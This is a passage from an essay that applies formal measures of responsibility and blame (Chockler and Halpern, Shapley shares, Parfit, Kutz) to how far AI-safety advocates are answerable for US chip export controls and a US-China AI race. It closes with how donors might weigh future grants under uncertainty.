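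Suppose a candidate wins an election 11 to 0. One voter's choice becomes decisive only if five others switch sides, making the vote 6 to 5, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the actual vote is 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each voter's responsibility is 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

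The USCC's 2024 report is a similar case. All 12 commissioners voted for it. If seven votes were enough to adopt it, five commissioners would have had to vote no before any one of the remaining votes became decisive, so each of the 12 scores 1/6 for its adoption. Michael Kuiken scores 1 for the Manhattan Project recommendation if nobody else would have proposed it.

For the chip controls, the advocates score 1/2 if either they or the hawks could have persuaded the officials alone, because removing the hawks would have made the advocates necessary. They score 1 if both groups were needed. These scores are much larger than the advocates' Shapley shares of 1/6 and 1/3 because the scores don't have to add up to 1. Parfit also warns in his later draft against treating blame as "some fixed quantity", since two murderers don't each deserve half the blame of one. Shapley shares are therefore a poor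 guide to fault, though they are useful for dividing credit.

### Foresight, intention and alternatives

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought the live bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because that was his expected responsibility before firing.

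Some invented figures show how this could work for an advocate in 2021. Suppose this advocate thought there was a 60% chance that the hawks could get the chip controls anyway, and a 40% chance that the controls needed both groups. The expected responsibility for the controls is then

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

If the advocate also thought the controls had a 30% chance of escalating the rivalry, regardless of who got them adopted, the advocate's degree of blame for escalation is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

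What the advocate should have known may matter more. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given what he believed, but a court may say he should have checked. If wider consultation in 2021 would have shown that the chance of escalation was 60%, the advocate's blame doubles to 0.42.

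Triolo says the people behind the controls never consulted a broad enough group of experts on China, supply chains and technology. Estevez says that before each major control, officials went through a checklist that asked whether the measure would work, whether BIS could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether allies were needed and what retaliation was likely. So officials did consider consequences, but the checklist could still miss slower ones, such as a decline in cooperation on safety.

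The general danger was foreseeable. In 2017, Dario Amodei warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and in 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote about arms races when it gave Georgetown the money to launch CSET. Ignorance would be a poor excuse for people in these circles, but they could have believed in good faith that Chinese leadership in AI was the greater danger.

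Few of the advocates seem to have wanted a race for its own sake, but hoping for a good result does not make someone blameless for knowingly taking a serious risk. Sullivan also publicly set the goal of the largest possible lead, which made competition part of the policy's purpose, whatever any former CSET researcher privately intended.

Chockler and Halpern leave intentions and alternatives out of their scores and say that moral judgments need both. Their example is President Truman, who was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, we have to ask what else he could have done and what would have followed.

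The advocates had alternatives. Khan himself had published a proposal under which allies would coordinate on equipment and China's civilian buyers would keep their access to chips. Triolo suggests direct talks with China about AGI, looser controls on hardware for running finished models, and admitting Chinese companies to the industry's safety forum. Some of these measures could have accompanied strict limits on the most powerful chips. The stronger criticism is therefore that the advocates did too little to combine controls with talks, not that they supported controls at all. But proposing talks does not ensure that either government will hold them, and little is known about what these officials proposed in private.

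### What "we" did

When the USCC recommended an AGI Manhattan Project in November 2024, members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether they were partly responsible. One wrote that "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay. Another felt no personal responsibility. A third asked whether "we" had made Aschenbrenner write what he did. Someone replied that he probably would not have written it without the movement's ideas and the people who had mentored him. The third commenter accepted this but denied that it put the whole community at fault, arguing that the atomic bomb had depended on the physicists of the 1930s in a similar way and that better norms among them might not have prevented it.

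One side considered what would have happened without the entire movement, and the other considered what would have happened without one ordinary forum member. The essay probably would not exist in the first case and would be exactly the same in the second. On Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility, a mentor whose help was necessary scores 1 for the essay, while a member who merely shared some of its ideas scores 0. Nobody outside the commission scores above 0 for the recommendation unless Kuiken or his colleagues used the essay, and the only evidence that they did is the timing.

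Parfit's later draft also counts against collective guilt, because he thought only individuals can deserve blame. On that view, if every member is blameless, so is the movement. Kutz's principle might still apply if members shared the project of beating China, but the participants disagreed about whether members did. One remembered arguments for beating China as the mainstream view in the movement just before ChatGPT, while another did not recognise that description.

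Harm caused by a loose movement may be closer to what Kutz (2010), in *Problematic Accountability*, calls an unstructured collective harm. His main example is pollution, which many people cause separately without a joint plan, and he accepts that the usual grounds for complicity are missing in such cases. "We" more accurately describes a few people who funded, mentored or promoted Aschenbrenner than everyone who reads the same forum, though even those few may not have wanted an arms race.

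Another critic in the discussion argued more broadly that the movement had spent years telling people superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so it should have expected some of them to ignore the warnings and try to build it first. A member replied by asking whether the movement should have lied, and pointed out that many people in it had argued against talking publicly about AI's power, so critics could not blame everyone equally.

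The critic is right that the danger was predictable, but silence would have kept the warnings from people who might have acted on them, and ChatGPT soon made AI's progress obvious anyway. A better option for Aschenbrenner was to describe the power of AGI without arguing for an American project to build it. He compared his circle to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, physicists who helped create nuclear weapons, so he evidently thought its members might have a large influence.

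### Two tests of consistency

A participant in the same discussion recalled effective altruists celebrating the export controls as a great success for their policy work. Some supporters of the controls also say a race with China was inevitable. People who say both may be using different assumptions about what would have happened without the advocates when they judge the benefits and the harms. If the hawks would have passed identical controls anyway, the advocates deserve little credit for slowing China and little blame for provoking it. If the controls depended on the advocates, the advocates are responsible for both effects.

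An advocate can consistently hold both views by saying that China's drive for self-sufficiency was inevitable but the chip limits were not, which is close to Estevez's position. The advocate then needs evidence that the limits did not make China try harder, and the changes in Chinese software and research are some reason to doubt that.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by blaming the advocates fully for the chip controls while giving them no credit for their other work. If a small network was powerful enough to direct the controls, its other work probably mattered too, including the reporting order, the research correcting exaggerated claims about China, and the arguments against an AGI Manhattan Project. Critics can reasonably withhold credit only if they think that work was also bad.

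The critic might answer that officials listened only to the hawkish advice. That is plausible, because people tend to welcome advice that supports what they already want. But if so, the controls came largely from what officials already wanted, and the advocates were less responsible for them than the critic first claimed.

Triolo avoids some of this difficulty by separating supporters of chip controls from the rest of the AI safety community, which he hopes will help change course. His argument has a different weak point. He says the controls will hold China back less and less as its own chips improve, but also that they may frighten Beijing into a conflict over Taiwan. Both could happen, since Beijing might act out of fear before its chips caught up. But the less the controls hold China back, the less reason it has to take that risk.

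### Deciding what to fund next

A donor deciding whether to fund more work on export controls in 2027 should ask how much the grant is likely to change and whether the change would be good. Knowing how much blame the advocates deserve for 2022 does not answer either question. The chip controls now have powerful supporters in Congress and the cabinet, so another grant to promote them will probably change less than the same money would have in 2020.

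Uncertainty about escalation also reduces the value of the grant. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a stricter rule would do 10 units of good and a 40% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. Its expected value is 6 − 4 = 2 units. If the grant has a 5% chance of deciding whether the government adopts the rule, it is worth 0.1 units. Now suppose a study could first establish which case is true. The donor would pay only if the rule was good, so the expected value would rise to

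0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.3 units.

With these invented figures, learning whether controls provoke China could triple the grant's value, before subtracting the cost of the study. No real study would be so conclusive, but a donor this unsure has good reason to pay for better evidence first.

Parfit gives an example of a sensible choice under such uncertainty. Ten miners are trapped by rising water in either shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Closing the first of three floodgates saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine in either case. The rescuers should close the third, even though they know one of the others would save all ten. For a donor who cannot tell whether China's progress or an arms race is the greater danger, supporting a narrower control and talks might be a similar choice. It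 would be worse than the best policy in either case, but it could avoid the worst mistakes.

Past decisions are still evidence of people's judgment. If an organisation recommended a control in 2021 and predicted how China would respond, a donor can compare the prediction with what happened. If it recommended the control without considering China's response, the donor has less reason to trust its next proposal, even if the hawks would have secured the control anyway.
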